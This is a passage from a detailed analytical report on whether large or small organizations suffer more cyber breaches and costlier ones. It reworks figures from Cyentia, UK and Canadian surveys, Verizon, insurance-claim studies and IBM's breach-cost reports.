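The multiples can't be taken literally as yearly rates per company. The study describes the top tier as having had 620 times more incidents than there are companies in it, and treats 0.53 as the fraction of the smallest firms that had an incident. The multiples cover rolling 12-month periods, and the database gains about 3,000 incidents a quarter, or 12,000 a year. At 620 incidents each, 20 companies would account for more than that total, and there are dozens of companies with revenue over $100 billion. The discrepancy is even larger for the smallest firms. If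 half of them had an incident each year, there would be over 2 million incidents a year in the United States alone.

A more sensible reading comes from a footnote to the study's chart of industries, which explains that a multiple above 1 means a high frequency of incidents for the number of firms and a multiple below 1 means a low one. That suggests this formula:

*multiple = tier's share of all incidents ÷ tier's share of all firms*

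On this reading, 620 means that giant companies have 620 times as many recorded incidents per firm as the average company. Small firms dominate that average, but it also includes larger ones, so giant companies have 620 ÷ 0.53, or about 1,170, times as many incidents per firm as the smallest tier. The published multiples are at least consistent with the formula, which requires them to average exactly 1 when weighted by the number of firms in each tier. Some must therefore be below 1 and others above it, as they are.

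This reading also gives believable rates. As an illustration, if all 12,000 incidents a year happened to the roughly 5 million US companies in the NCSES count, the average would be 0.0024 incidents per company per year. A giant company would have 620 times that rate, or about 1.5 incidents a year, and a very small one would have 0.53 times that rate, or about one incident every 800 years. Using a worldwide population would lower both rates but not change the ratio between them.

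The other ratio is only 5.8 partly because repeat incidents at the same company don't raise it. In the illustration, if incidents were random, a giant company averaging 1.5 a year would have a 77% chance of at least one, and the smallest firms would have a 0.13% chance. That lowers the ratio from 1,170 to about 600, and it would fall further if a few giants had most of the incidents. Cyentia acknowledges in *Could we have multiple security incidents in a single year?* (2025) that models which allow for repeat incidents are more realistic, but it left them out of the main study for simplicity.

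The rest of the difference, roughly a factor of 100, comes from Cyentia's database-only denominator, because a small firm is much less likely to be in the database than a giant one. The effect on the comparison is:

*ratio among firms in the database = ratio among all firms × (share of small firms in the database ÷ share of large firms in the database)*

The last term has to be about 1 in 100 to get from about 600 to 5.8. If every giant company has ever been in the database, then about 1% of the smallest firms have. One percent of 5 million US companies is 50,000, which is a plausible number of small victims for a database of more than 150,000 incidents, so the two ratios don't contradict each other.

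The database-only denominator also limits how large the ratio can get. A firm enters the database by having an incident. The study's trends cover 17 years, from 2008 to 2024, so the lowest possible rate for a firm with an incident in that period is one in 17, or about 6% a year. A firm with an incident every year has a rate of 100%, only 17 times as high. Cyentia's statistical model is more complicated than this, but the basic limit should still apply. Even if small firms in general were almost never attacked, the ones in the database would appear to have an incident every decade or two.

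Cyentia defends its choice by arguing that firms likely to have future incidents have probably already had one. Earlier editions also gave a lower estimate based on a different denominator, but the 2025 edition dropped it. Using only the higher estimate is reasonable for a company that would rather overestimate its risk, but not for comparing firms of different sizes, because it overstates the risk for small firms far more than for large ones.

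The study's overall probability has the same problem. Its 9.3% yearly chance of an incident describes a typical firm among those with a recorded incident in their history. If that rate applied to all 5 million US companies, there would be about 470,000 victims a year, nearly 40 times the number of incidents in the public record.

The multiples are based only on incidents that became public, and a giant company's incidents are much more likely to become public. The multiples also use the most recent year of data, where Cyentia warns that reporting delays can cause large swings in each tier's share. The true ratio of incidents per firm could be well below 1,170.

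### How the gap has changed since 2008

The gap between the largest and smallest companies has narrowed by both of Cyentia's measures. The annual probability has more than doubled for small firms since 2008 and has fallen for companies with over $100 billion in revenue. The study's summary puts the fall at 50% and defines small firms as those under $1 billion, but its main text puts the fall at a third and the limit at $100 million. If small firms' probability doubled, the ratio of the largest companies' probability to theirs is now a quarter of what it was using the summary's figure, or a third using the main text's.

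The multiples changed even more. In 2009 they appear to have been 0.24 for the smallest firms and 3,600 for the largest, a ratio of 15,000. The ratio is now about 1,170.

The surveys support the claim that large firms are improving, but neither shows small firms getting worse. In Canada, the rate for large firms fell from 37% to 30% between 2021 and 2023, while the rate for small and medium-sized businesses fell by one to two points. In the UK, the rate of non-phishing crime at large firms fell sharply in the latest survey. The share of all UK businesses reporting a breach or attack also dropped from 50% to 43% between the 2023/2024 and 2024/2025 surveys, and DSIT attributes that drop to micro and small firms. The surveys cover only a few years, so they can't rule out an earlier rise among small firms.

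Cyentia's database can't show what caused the trend. The study suggests that criminals have moved towards attacking many easy targets, that small firms put more of their business online than they could defend, and that regulation and bigger budgets made large companies harder to breach. Ali Dehghantanha, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Guelph, says in the Canadian Press article that professional hackers used to ignore small businesses because attacking them took too much work for the money it earned, and that AI has reduced the work enough to make it worthwhile. This more recent explanation is plausible, and it would narrow the gap further, but most of Cyentia's trend happened before criminals had useful AI tools.

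Changes in disclosure could also explain some of the rise among small firms. Recorded incidents of all kinds grew from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to 3,000 in 2024. Cyentia attributes part of the early growth to new laws that required companies to disclose breaches, and suspects that later rules added many minor data losses to the record. If small firms began to disclose incidents they would once have kept quiet, their recorded probability of an incident would rise even if attacks did not.

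### What insurance claims could add

An insurer knows exactly how many policies it has sold, so it can calculate a claim frequency by dividing the number of claims in a year by the number of policies in force. This avoids Cyentia's problem with the denominator, since the insurer also counts customers who never had an incident. NetDiligence's study starts from claims, so it can't be used to calculate a claim frequency.

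Claim frequency has a different bias because large companies usually have higher deductibles, the part of a loss they pay themselves before insurance covers the rest. A £50,000 loss might lead to a claim from a shop but not from a supermarket chain, so the large company's frequency would look too low. Insured firms aren't typical either. In the UK, DSIT found that 47% of businesses had some form of cyber insurance, with higher rates among small (55%) and medium-sized ones (61%). In Canada, only 22% did in 2023, according to Statistics Canada. Insurers can also refuse applicants with poor security, which would remove some of the firms most likely to have a breach.

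### Comparing the ratios

The table lists the main ratios in order. "All" means a comparison with businesses of every size, because the source gives no separate figure for small ones.

| Source and measure | Smaller group | Larger group | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, any breach or attack | 1–9 employees: 42% | 250 or more: 69% | 1.6 |
| Statistics Canada, incidents with an impact, 2023 | 10–249 employees: 16% | 250 or more: 30% | 1.9 |
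| Global News, the same survey for 2021 | 10–49 employees: 16% | 250 or more: 37% | 2.3 |
| DSIT, any cyber crime | 1–9 employees: 17% | 250 or more: 48% | 2.8 |
| DSIT, non-phishing crime, three-year average | All: 3% | 250 or more: 12% | 3.7 |
| Cyentia Institute, relative probability | Under $10 million: 0.60 | Over $100 billion: 3.46 | 5.8 |
| DSIT, ransomware including failed attempts | All: 1% | 250 or more: 7% | 7 |
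| Verizon, breaches per firm, using US firm counts | Up to 1,000 employees | More than 1,000 | 42 |
| Cyentia Institute, incidents per firm | Under $10 million: 0.53 | Over $100 billion: 620 | 1,170 |

Much of the spread comes from how each source defines a large firm. The UK and Canadian surveys count a firm with 250 employees as large, and most firms in that group probably have hundreds of employees rather than tens of thousands. Cyentia's top tier contains only companies that are among the biggest in the world, so its middle tiers are a better match for the other sources. Compared with the smallest firms, the ratio is 14 for companies with $100 million to $1 billion in revenue and 60 for those with $1 billion to $10 billion. Verizon's 42 falls between the two, which is about where a typical company with a few thousand employees would be. Cyentia's and Verizon's cases therefore agree fairly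 well for companies of similar size.

The per-firm rates calculated from counts still show a larger gap between large and small firms than the surveys do. Ransomware is the best attack to compare, because the victim always knows about it. In Verizon's ransomware cases, the rate per firm is 27 times as high for large firms as for small ones. In the UK survey, it is about 7 times as high, with a range of 4 to 15. The different cutoffs probably explain some of that difference. The rest may be due to Verizon's data missing some attacks on small firms, although the UK figure also includes failed attempts.

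For a company with a few hundred employees, the surveys are the better guide, and they suggest a yearly risk about two to four times that of a small firm. They are of little use for estimating the risk at a company with 50,000 employees, because they put it in the same group as one with 300. Only the public record separates the two sizes, but it is also the source most likely to miss incidents at small firms.

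## Allowing for detection, disclosure and visibility

Large organizations have the higher breach rate per organization in every source so far, but all of these sources leave out breaches that nobody noticed or that the victim kept quiet. If small organizations miss or hide more of their breaches, the real gap is narrower than it looks, and small organizations could even have the higher rate.

Large organizations are also better known and hold more valuable data, which may attract more attacks. That part of the gap in breach rates is real but may not come from size itself. If so, a small organization with unusually valuable data could have a risk closer to a large one's.

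### How many breaches small firms would have to miss

In the UK survey, 69% of large firms and 42% of micro firms reported a breach or attack. If *d* is the share of affected firms that notice and report at least one, then

*true rate = reported rate ÷ d*

The two groups have the same true rate when *d* for micro firms is about 61% (42 ÷ 69) of *d* for large firms. If it is lower than that, micro firms have the higher true rate. For example, if 90% of affected large firms notice and report something, the true rate for large firms is 77%. The true rate for micro firms would be higher than 77% if fewer than 55% of affected micro firms noticed and reported something.

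The threshold is lower for individual attacks, because a firm with several attacks has several chances to notice one. At the earlier estimates of 0.54 reported attacks per micro firm and 1.17 per large firm, the share of attacks that micro firms notice would have to be less than 47% of the share that large firms notice.

The same division gives a break-even point for the other survey measures.

| Measure | Large ÷ small | The order reverses if small firms' share is below |
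|---|---|---|
| UK, any breach or attack | 1.6 | 61% of large firms' |
| Canada, incidents with an impact, 2023 | 1.9 | 53% |
| UK, any cyber crime | 2.8 | 35% |
| UK, non-phishing crime, three-year average | 3.7 | 27% |
| UK, ransomware including failed attempts | 7 | 14% |

Whether small firms miss this much probably depends on the type of attack. A firm without monitoring can easily overlook malware that quietly copies files, but the owner of a five-person firm may hear about every phishing email. Ransomware is the hardest to miss, so the 14% threshold seems unlikely to be met. However, the ransomware row also includes attempts that a firm's software may have blocked without anyone noticing.

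### An Italian estimate of the missing attacks

*Cyber attacks* (Biancotti, 2017) tried to measure what small and large firms leave out when they report attacks. The Bank of Italy had asked a random sample of 4,271 Italian non-financial firms with at least 20 employees how many cyber attacks had affected them in the past year. The survey counted only attacks that had some consequence, however minor or brief.

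| Employees | Reported an attack | Did not answer | Rate among firms that answered | Corrected for missed attacks | Also counting non-answers as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–49 | 29.2% | 7.6% | 31.6% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| 50–199 | 31.3% | 11.1% | 35.1% | 42.0% | 48.4% |
| 200–499 | 36.7% | 17.9% | 44.7% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| 500 or more | 34.8% | 25.9% | 46.9% | 46.8% | 62.8% |
| **Largest ÷ smallest** | **1.2** | **3.4** | **1.5** | **1.2** | **1.5** |

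A quarter of the largest firms gave no answer about attacks, but fewer than 5% of them skipped a question about who handled their cybersecurity. Biancotti infers that most of the firms that didn't answer about attacks had something to hide. This is better evidence of reluctance to disclose attacks than the UK survey offers, since DSIT has no direct evidence for its suspicion that badly hit organizations decline to take part.

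Silence alone could reverse the order only if silent firms in the smallest group had a much higher attack rate than silent firms in the largest. If every silent firm in the smallest group had an attack and no silent firm in the largest group did, the rates would be 36.8% and 34.8%. If about 8% of the silent firms in the largest group had also had an attack, the two rates would be equal.

To correct for missed attacks, Biancotti needed a sign of poor detection that was unrelated to a firm's chance of being attacked. The survey also asked about the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States that was often in the news. Biancotti reasoned that a respondent who had never heard of it probably knew little about cyber threats either. If such a respondent reported no attacks, Biancotti replaced the answer with one that a statistical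 model predicted from the firm's size, region, industry and exports. This raised the estimated attack rate for the smallest firms by almost seven points and left the rate for the largest unchanged.

The method probably exaggerates the correction because it discards "no" answers from firms that had never heard of TTIP but keeps their reports of attacks. The estimated rate therefore rises even if knowing about TTIP is unrelated to detecting attacks. Discarded and missing answers make up 23.3% of the weighted sample, and 30.2% of all firms reported an attack. Dividing 30.2 by the remaining 76.7 gives 39.4%, almost the same as Biancotti's corrected figure of 39.7% for all firms, so nearly the whole correction depends on assuming that the discarded answers were worthless. The link between knowing about TTIP and reporting an attack is also weak. It is statistically significant in the full sample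 but not in a smaller one with data on employees' skills.

The model also has an error in the other direction, because it is fitted to the remaining firms' answers as if those firms had noticed every attack against them, which they surely hadn't.

Taken at face value, the correction implies that the share of attacks noticed by the smallest firms in the survey is about 83% of the share noticed by the largest. The order would reverse only if that figure were below 67%, which would require a correction more than twice as large. The data are ten years old and leave out firms with fewer than 20 employees, where detection is probably worst.

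### How breaches at large firms become public

A public database can include only breaches that somebody disclosed, whereas survey respondents can report a breach anonymously. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US nonprofit, uses government agencies and news reports to compile one of the databases that researchers use most. *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules that determine which breaches reach it.

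State laws require a company to tell people when it loses their personal data. The law that applies depends on where the affected person lives, not on where the company is. Many states don't collect or publish these notices, and three had no notification law at any time between 2005 and 2017. A retailer with customers in every state will almost certainly have to send notices in a state that publishes them, while a local shop in a state that doesn't can notify all its customers without creating a public record.

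Companies listed on a stock exchange had an additional duty to disclose "materially important" incidents in a public filing, under guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Private companies of the same size had no such obligation to investors.

Minimum thresholds have a similar effect. The US health department publishes details of health data breaches that affect at least 500 people. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* counts 6,612 such breaches between October 2009 and December 2025. A medical practice with 400 patients could lose all its records and not appear on the list, while a hospital with 200,000 patients would appear after losing 0.25% of its records.

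Lawsuits and press coverage also make breaches at large organizations more visible. When the US retailer Target lost the data of almost 70 million customers in 2013, it faced class actions and investigations by state prosecutors, and its annual report listed $292 million in related expenses. Few lawyers would bring a class action for a shop's 300 customers. To check the database's coverage, Kamiya and colleagues searched major newswires for attacks in 2012 and found 18, 17 of which were in the database. This suggests that the database covers attacks reported in the press well, but the check can't show how many other attacks it misses.

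Chang, Jayachandran and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve Board point out in *On the Anatomy of Cyberattacks* (2024) that large companies may also have both the incentive and the resources to keep an attack quiet, while small companies may never discover theirs or may not bother to report them. The researchers make no correction because the bias could go either way. Disclosure bias seems more likely to inflate the figures for large companies, at least where personal data is involved, because a breach is hard to keep secret when the company has to notify a million customers.

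### Visibility and value

Kamiya and colleagues studied which listed US companies were successfully attacked between 2005 and 2017. They counted only hacking and malware attacks by outsiders that exposed personal information, and they assigned attacks on subsidiaries to the listed parent. They found 307 attacks on 224 companies. In their data, a company had a 0.47% chance of at least one such attack per year.

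The companies with attacks were much larger than the rest, with median assets of $10.3 billion compared with $0.8 billion. They were also better known, since 52% were in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, compared with 11% of the others. Kamiya and colleagues used a probit regression to separate these effects. This model estimates how each characteristic changes the probability of an attack while holding the others constant. The controls include the company's age, profitability, debt, growth, research spending and industry, as well as the year.

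The coefficients are easier to read as probabilities. For a company that starts at the average risk of 0.47% a year:

- Ten times the assets raises the risk to about 1.7%.
- Membership of the Fortune 500 raises it to about 1.2%.
- Both together raise it to about 3.7%.
- A 10-point increase in the share of assets that are intangible (such as brands, software and customer data) raises it to about 0.6%.

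So larger companies still face more risk than smaller ones with similar visibility and similar kinds of assets, and visibility and value add to that risk. Every company in the sample was listed and subject to the same SEC guidance, so differences in those rules can't explain the result, though differences in press interest could. A company with ten times the assets has only about 3.5 times the risk, so risk rises much more slowly than size.

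Research spending made no detectable difference. That shouldn't reassure a company with valuable designs, because the sample excludes thefts of trade secrets, which notification laws don't cover.

Chang and colleagues included private businesses, nonprofits and government bodies. They took 1,220 hacks for 2005 to 2019 from the same database, matched them to a directory of US business locations, and added a random sample of about 415,000 other locations. Their model controls for industry, state and year. At the level of whole institutions, being a listed company multiplied the odds of a recorded attack by 9.3, and each additional 100 employees raised the odds by 2.1%.

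The effect of each additional employee is small, but it compounds. A thousand more employees raise the odds by 23%, 10,000 more multiply them by about 8, and 50,000 more would multiply them by over 30,000. That last figure is absurd, so the model can't describe small firms and giant ones equally well. The multiplier of 9.3 for listed companies is also hard to interpret. The average institution in the sample has seven employees, so the multiplier probably includes some of the effect of size, as well as the effect of listed companies' stricter disclosure duties.

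It isn't obvious in theory that larger firms should have more successful attacks. Chang and colleagues note that criminals may prefer large victims because they can pay more, but those victims may respond by investing in security until they are no more attractive than anyone else. Kamiya and colleagues have a simple model of that investment. A company that would lose *C* in an attack chooses the yearly probability *p* that minimizes its total cost:

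*total cost = p × C + A ÷ p*

The first term is the expected loss from attacks. The second is the cost of security, which rises steeply as *p* approaches zero. *A* measures how expensive the company is to protect. The best choice is *p* = √(*A* ÷ *C*). If all companies were equally expensive to protect, a company with four times as much to lose would have half the probability of an attack.

The regressions show the opposite pattern, which the model can produce only if *A* grows faster than *C*. For a company with four times the potential loss to have twice the probability, protecting it would have to be 16 times as expensive. That is plausible for an organization with far more systems and more determined attackers, but it's also possible that large companies spend less on security than the optimal amount in the model.

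### Hospitals under one reporting rule

Studies of US hospitals avoid several of these problems. The law requires all hospitals to report breaches of patient data to the health department, and researchers can use a full list of hospitals as the denominator.

Ge Bai, John Jiang and Renee Flasher studied the reports from October 2009 to December 2016. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Teaching hospitals, large facilities more prone to data breaches*, 216 hospitals reported 257 breaches, including breaches of paper records, and 33 hospitals had more than one. Healio's *Cybersecurity should be a research priority for hospitals* (2017) describes how the researchers linked 141 acute care hospitals with breaches to the cost reports those hospitals had filed with Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

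The breached hospitals had a median of 262 beds, against 134 for the others. According to an article circulated by Risk Based Security, 37% of the breached hospitals were major teaching hospitals, compared with 9% of those without a breach. The odds of a reported breach were therefore about six times as high for major teaching hospitals. Bai and colleagues think this is because quality improvement, research and education all need broad access to patient records, which makes the records harder to protect.

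The 500-person threshold distorts this comparison less than it would for medical practices, since even a small hospital has thousands of patients. It still has some effect, because the median breach affected only 1,847 people. Many others probably fell just short of 500, and a small hospital's breaches are more likely to be among them.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches*, Dolezel, Beauvais and colleagues (2023) predicted which of 1,032 US counties had a hospital breach in 2022. The strongest predictor was inpatient workload, measured as the number of occupied beds multiplied by the severity of patients' conditions. Because they averaged hospitals within each county, the result may partly reflect that counties with big hospitals also have more hospitals. They also cite a 2018 study of more than 6,000 health facilities that linked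 breaches to the number of beds and outpatient visits.

One study they cite, by Angst and colleagues, instead found that smaller and nonacademic hospitals were more likely to have a breach. The link between larger size and more breaches therefore doesn't always hold, even in an industry with a common reporting rule.

### Why better-secured organizations can have more incidents

Hospitals that have had breaches also spend more on technology. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* compares hospitals that had a breach with hospitals that never did. The breached hospitals had 1.5 times as many beds on average but spent 3.9 times as much on IT staff ($8.5 million a year compared with $2.2 million), or about 2.5 times as much per bed. Not all of this money went to security, but the difference is still surprising if one expects better-resourced IT departments to prevent breaches.

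Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, warn that simple correlations like this one can be spurious. They propose a causal model in which harm depends on latent factors, including security and exposure, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from several imperfect signs. An organization with more to attack usually buys more security, so a comparison that leaves out exposure can make security look harmful.

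A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that good security halves the risk of a breach for every organization.

| | Low exposure | High exposure | Share with high exposure | Overall breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good security | 2% | 20% | 80% | 16.4% |
| Poor security | 4% | 40% | 10% | 7.6% |

The well-secured organizations have more than twice as many breaches overall, even though each would be worse off without its security.

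Kamiya and colleagues' data contains an example of this reversal. In a raw comparison, companies with attacks were more likely to have a board risk committee (8.2% compared with 5.4%). After controlling for size, industry and other characteristics, a risk committee is associated with about 70% less risk of an attack. Most of the raw difference comes from financial companies, where these committees are common.

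Breaches can also affect security maturity, because companies improve their security after an attack. Over the three years starting with the year of an attack, the share of companies whose boards monitored risk rose by 19 percentage points more among attacked companies than among similar companies that weren't attacked. A survey that asks about security and past breaches at the same time would mix measures added after a breach with those already in place.

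Exposure can be hard to see from outside. *Understanding cyber risk drivers and impacts on firms*, which uses Bank of Italy surveys and company accounts from 2014 to 2022, finds a significantly higher risk of attack among firms that adopt cloud computing and e-commerce. Two firms with the same headcount and security measures could differ a great deal in their use of these technologies.

Whether to control for exposure depends on the question. Testing whether security measures work requires comparing organizations with similar exposure. But exposure is part of what makes large organizations different, so a study of whether they have more breaches should not control for it.

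### The gap that remains

The corrections most weaken the size gap in the UK's broadest measure, the share of firms reporting a breach or attack. Large firms are 1.5 times as likely to report one as firms with 10 to 49 employees, the closest UK match to Biancotti's smallest group. If the detection rate of these small UK firms is also 83% of that of large firms, the ratio falls to about 1.2, a minor difference. For micro firms, nobody has measured detection well enough to rule out a reversal of the gap. The gap in non-phishing crime is much harder to explain this way, because small firms would have to miss or hide nearly three-quarters of the crimes that large firms would have reported.

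Among very large companies, the evidence that incidents really increase with size is better than the disclosure problems suggest. In the Cyentia Institute's data, incidents per firm rise about fourfold, on average, with each tenfold increase in revenue. Kamiya and colleagues found a similar factor of 3.5 for a tenfold increase in assets, even though they compared only listed companies and controlled for industry and visibility. Both results rely on public records, so they aren't independent, and Cyentia's ratio of 1,170 between giant companies and the smallest could still be several times too high.

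None of these corrections can account for breaches that nobody noticed. Kamiya and colleagues could find both the breach date and the discovery date for 40 attacks on listed companies, and the average delay was 47 days. Dolezel and colleagues mention a healthcare breach that went undetected for more than seven years. The comparison between large and small organizations is therefore least reliable for quiet thefts of trade secrets, which can be among the most serious compromises.

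## Comparing the severity of breaches by size

A breach usually costs a large organization more money than a small one, but it takes a bigger share of the small organization's revenue. Which group suffers more serious breaches therefore depends on how severity is measured and on how much more often large organizations have incidents. By one rough estimate, a company with $2 billion in revenue is about 25 times as likely as one with $20 million to lose $5 million or more to an incident in a given year, but slightly less likely to lose 5% of its revenue.

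### Losses in dollars

The table shows the losses in the Cyentia Institute's public records, adjusted for inflation.

| Yearly revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| Over $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

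The 95th percentile loss, which only one incident in 20 exceeds, rises about 29-fold from the smallest companies to the largest, while the median rises only about sixfold. Large and small companies therefore differ most in their worst incidents. The 95th percentile seems to level off among the largest companies, though. When Cyentia splits the top group at $100 billion, the two resulting groups have 95th percentiles of $259 million and $269 million.

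Verizon finds the same pattern in US insurance claims from 2019 to 2025, but the losses are much smaller. The median loss was about $38,000 for companies with under $25 million in revenue, $96,000 for those with $25 million to $250 million, and $283,000 for those with more than $250 million. The costliest 2.5% of claims started at about $1 million for the smallest companies and $22 million for the largest.

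Cyentia's median loss for small companies is about nine times Verizon's. Cyentia's small-company category includes larger companies than Verizon's, but a more important reason is probably that most incidents in its database have no recorded loss. A small company's loss is unlikely to become public without something unusual, such as a lawsuit. The source matters even within Cyentia's own data, where the median loss for 2024 incidents found through news coverage was $28.5 million, 30 times that year's median in its usual database.

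Insurance claims have different biases. Verizon adds the deductible back to each loss but leaves out claims where the loss was smaller than the deductible. If a large company has a $250,000 deductible, none of its losses below that amount appear, so its median looks too high. Extreme losses can look too small, because large companies often stack policies from several insurers and a claim on one policy may show only part of the loss. Verizon's figures therefore probably overstate the gap between large and small companies in typical losses and understate it in extreme ones.

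### Losses relative to revenue

In Verizon's smallest group, the most expensive 10% of claims cost at least 3% of a year's revenue, and the most expensive 2.5% cost over 7%. In the two larger groups, the threshold for the most expensive 2.5% was no more than 2% of a year's revenue.

The Cyentia Institute also concludes that the relative burden is heavier for smaller businesses. Its dollar figures give a sense of how much heavier. For a company with $20 million in revenue, the median loss in its tier would be 1.8% of revenue and the 95th percentile would be 46%. For a company with $2 billion, they would be 0.09% and 3%. (The $20 million company is near the low end of a wide tier, but this matters little, because Cyentia's two groups below $100 million have similar medians, $329,000 and $403,000.)

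In Cyentia's latest figures, one incident in 20 costs more than 117% of the victim's yearly revenue. Most of these victims must be small. Among companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue, only one incident in 20 costs more than $61.8 million, which is at most about 6% of revenue. The 117% figure is hard to reconcile with Verizon's claims, and is probably also so high because small companies' losses become public only when they are exceptional.

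Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A loss of 2% of revenue would equal a full year's profit for a supermarket with a 2% margin, but only a fifteenth of a year's profit for a software company with a 30% margin. A small company with little cash can fail because of a loss that it could have repaid over three years.

### Why a fixed threshold makes large companies look worse

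NetDiligence's claims study covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024 and attributes 98% of them to companies with under $2 billion in revenue. That figure seems to include the 32% of claims with no recorded revenue. Leaving those out would lower the share only to about 97%.

The costs look very different. NetDiligence (2025) says in a press release that its financial analysis uses the 9,171 claims that cost at least $1,000.

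| | Under $2 billion | $2 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of at least $1,000 | 8,936 | 235 |
| Claims of at least $5 million | 66 | 56 |
| Share that reached $5 million | 0.7% | 24% |
| Average revenue | $108 million | $12.5 billion |

A claim from a large company was about 32 times as likely to reach $5 million as one from a smaller company. But smaller companies filed so many more claims that they accounted for more than half of those that reached $5 million.

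Five million dollars is 4.6% of the average smaller company's revenue and 0.04% of the average large company's. A breach would have to cost the large company about $580 million to take the same share of its revenue.

A fixed threshold can create a gap between large and small companies even when breaches cost them the same share of revenue. Suppose that, at companies of every size, half of breaches cost 0.1% of revenue, 49% cost 1%, and 1% cost 5%. For a company with $100 million in revenue, these losses would be $100,000, $1 million and $5 million, so one breach in 100 would reach the threshold. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the smallest loss would be $10 million, so every breach would reach the threshold.

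Average costs also rise more slowly than revenue. According to Accounting Today's *Large orgs represent only 2% of cyber claims, but 51% of costs*, large companies accounted for 51% of the total cost in the NetDiligence data. Their average claim cost about 40 times as much as a smaller company's. Since the average large company has 116 times the revenue, its average claim took about a third as large a share of revenue.

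The averages for large companies are unstable, however. Among claims that included crisis services, such as forensic investigators and lawyers, large-company incidents cost an average of $11.9 million each over the five years but only $4.9 million in 2024. The five-year average is based on just 115 claims, so a few very large ones could account for most of it.

### What IBM's average can show

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global average cost of $4.99 million per breach, 12% more than the year before. The study covers only breached organizations, so it doesn't measure how common breaches are. Industrial Cyber's *Data breach costs for critical infrastructure sector exceed $5 million* (2023) reports that 95% of the organizations in an earlier edition of the study had experienced more than one breach, which is not evidence that 95% of all organizations have.

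Some press coverage also gets the average wrong. The $6 million in the title of ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) is IBM's average for model inversion attacks, in which an attacker extracts sensitive data from an AI model. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), from the law firm Baker Donelson, puts that average more precisely at $6.07 million.

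IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains how the researchers calculate these costs. They interview people at each organization who know about the breach, such as executives, finance managers and security staff. For each kind of cost, the interviewee marks an amount on a number line instead of giving an exact figure, which protects confidentiality and makes people more willing to answer. The researchers then assign the costs to four activities:

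- detecting and investigating the breach
- notifying the people affected and the regulators
- responding afterwards, for example with credit monitoring, legal work and fines
- losing business through downtime, departing customers and a damaged reputation

The last group makes IBM's measure broader than an insurance claim but less certain, because the researchers have to extrapolate the value of lost customers. IBM acknowledges that its sample is not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. IBM also believes that organizations with more mature security programmes are overrepresented.

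The average leaves out very small and very large breaches. The 2025 edition includes only those with 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records, and the 2026 edition has a similar restriction. The study would exclude a shop that lost 300 customers' details and a retailer that lost 70 million.

This restriction matters for comparisons by size. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2023* (2023) breaks the average down by headcount.

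| Employees | 2022 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | $2.92 million | $3.31 million |
| 500–1,000 | $2.71 million | $3.29 million |
| 1,001–5,000 | $4.06 million | $4.87 million |
| 5,001–10,000 | $5.18 million | $4.33 million |
| 10,001–25,000 | $5.56 million | $5.46 million |
| More than 25,000 | $5.69 million | $5.42 million |

In the 2023 edition, the average breach cost at the largest organizations was only 1.6 times that at the smallest. The gap is much smaller than in the other sources, probably because the study compares breaches with a similar number of records. It leaves out the huge breaches that only organizations with many customers can have, and the minor ones that are probably most common at small organizations. Per employee, breaches still cost the smallest organizations far more, an average of at least $6,600 compared with at most $220 at the largest.

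Neighbouring rows in the table are not worth comparing. Between the two editions, the average cost rose by $810,000 for organizations with 1,001–5,000 employees and fell by $850,000 for those with 5,001–10,000. IBM recruits different organizations every year, so these changes may only reflect who took part.

A small company shouldn't expect a typical incident to cost $3.3 million either. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), a study of the insurer's own claims, opens with IBM's 2025 average of more than $10.2 million for a US breach. Chubb's US claims that year averaged $4.4 million for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue and $142,000 for those with under $100 million. IBM counts some costs that insurance doesn't cover, but much of the difference is probably due to the minor incidents that IBM excludes.

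### Records, secrets and harm to others

The number of records taken depends on how many people's data an organization holds, which may have little to do with its headcount or revenue. Chubb describes a ransomware attack on one of its small or medium-sized customers in which the company's software blocked most of the encryption, but the criminals still copied the health information and Social Security numbers of over 4 million people. Most large companies never have a breach involving that many records.

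One breach of 4 million people's records cost Chubb $4.7 million, including $2.4 million to notify people and $1.2 million for credit monitoring. That is slightly more than a dollar per person. At the average of $165 per record in IBM's 2023 Cost of a Data Breach Report, it would have cost $660 million. IBM warns against applying its average to breaches of millions of records, and Cyentia also finds that losses don't rise in proportion to the number of records. Much of the work, such as finding out how the attackers got in, costs about the same whether they took 10,000 records or 4 million.

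Counting records makes even less sense for trade secrets. In IBM's 2023 edition, 34% of breaches involved intellectual property, which cost an average of $156 per record, compared with $183 for customers' personal data. A stolen formula might be a single record and still be worth more than the rest of the company. Insurance claims don't capture this loss well either. Verizon sorts insured losses into money taken by criminals, business interruption, response and recovery, and liability to others, none of which covers sales lost to a competitor that copied the company's product.

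The best evidence on this measure is still the UK survey, in which large businesses lost such assets more often than others. But that finding is based on about three companies, and the survey doesn't measure how much the loss mattered. A drug company with 30 employees and one promising compound could lose nearly all its value in a single theft, while a large drug company would still have its other products.

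A breach at a large company can also do more damage to others. An attack in August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks. According to Chubb, the company reported a pre-tax loss of £485 million, but the estimated cost to the UK economy was £1.9 billion, and the attack affected more than 5,000 UK organizations. Many of them were presumably small suppliers that were not breached themselves. A comparison based only on the victim's losses would leave out most of this harm.

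### Combining frequency and severity

The yearly chance of a severe loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by the chance that the incident is severe:

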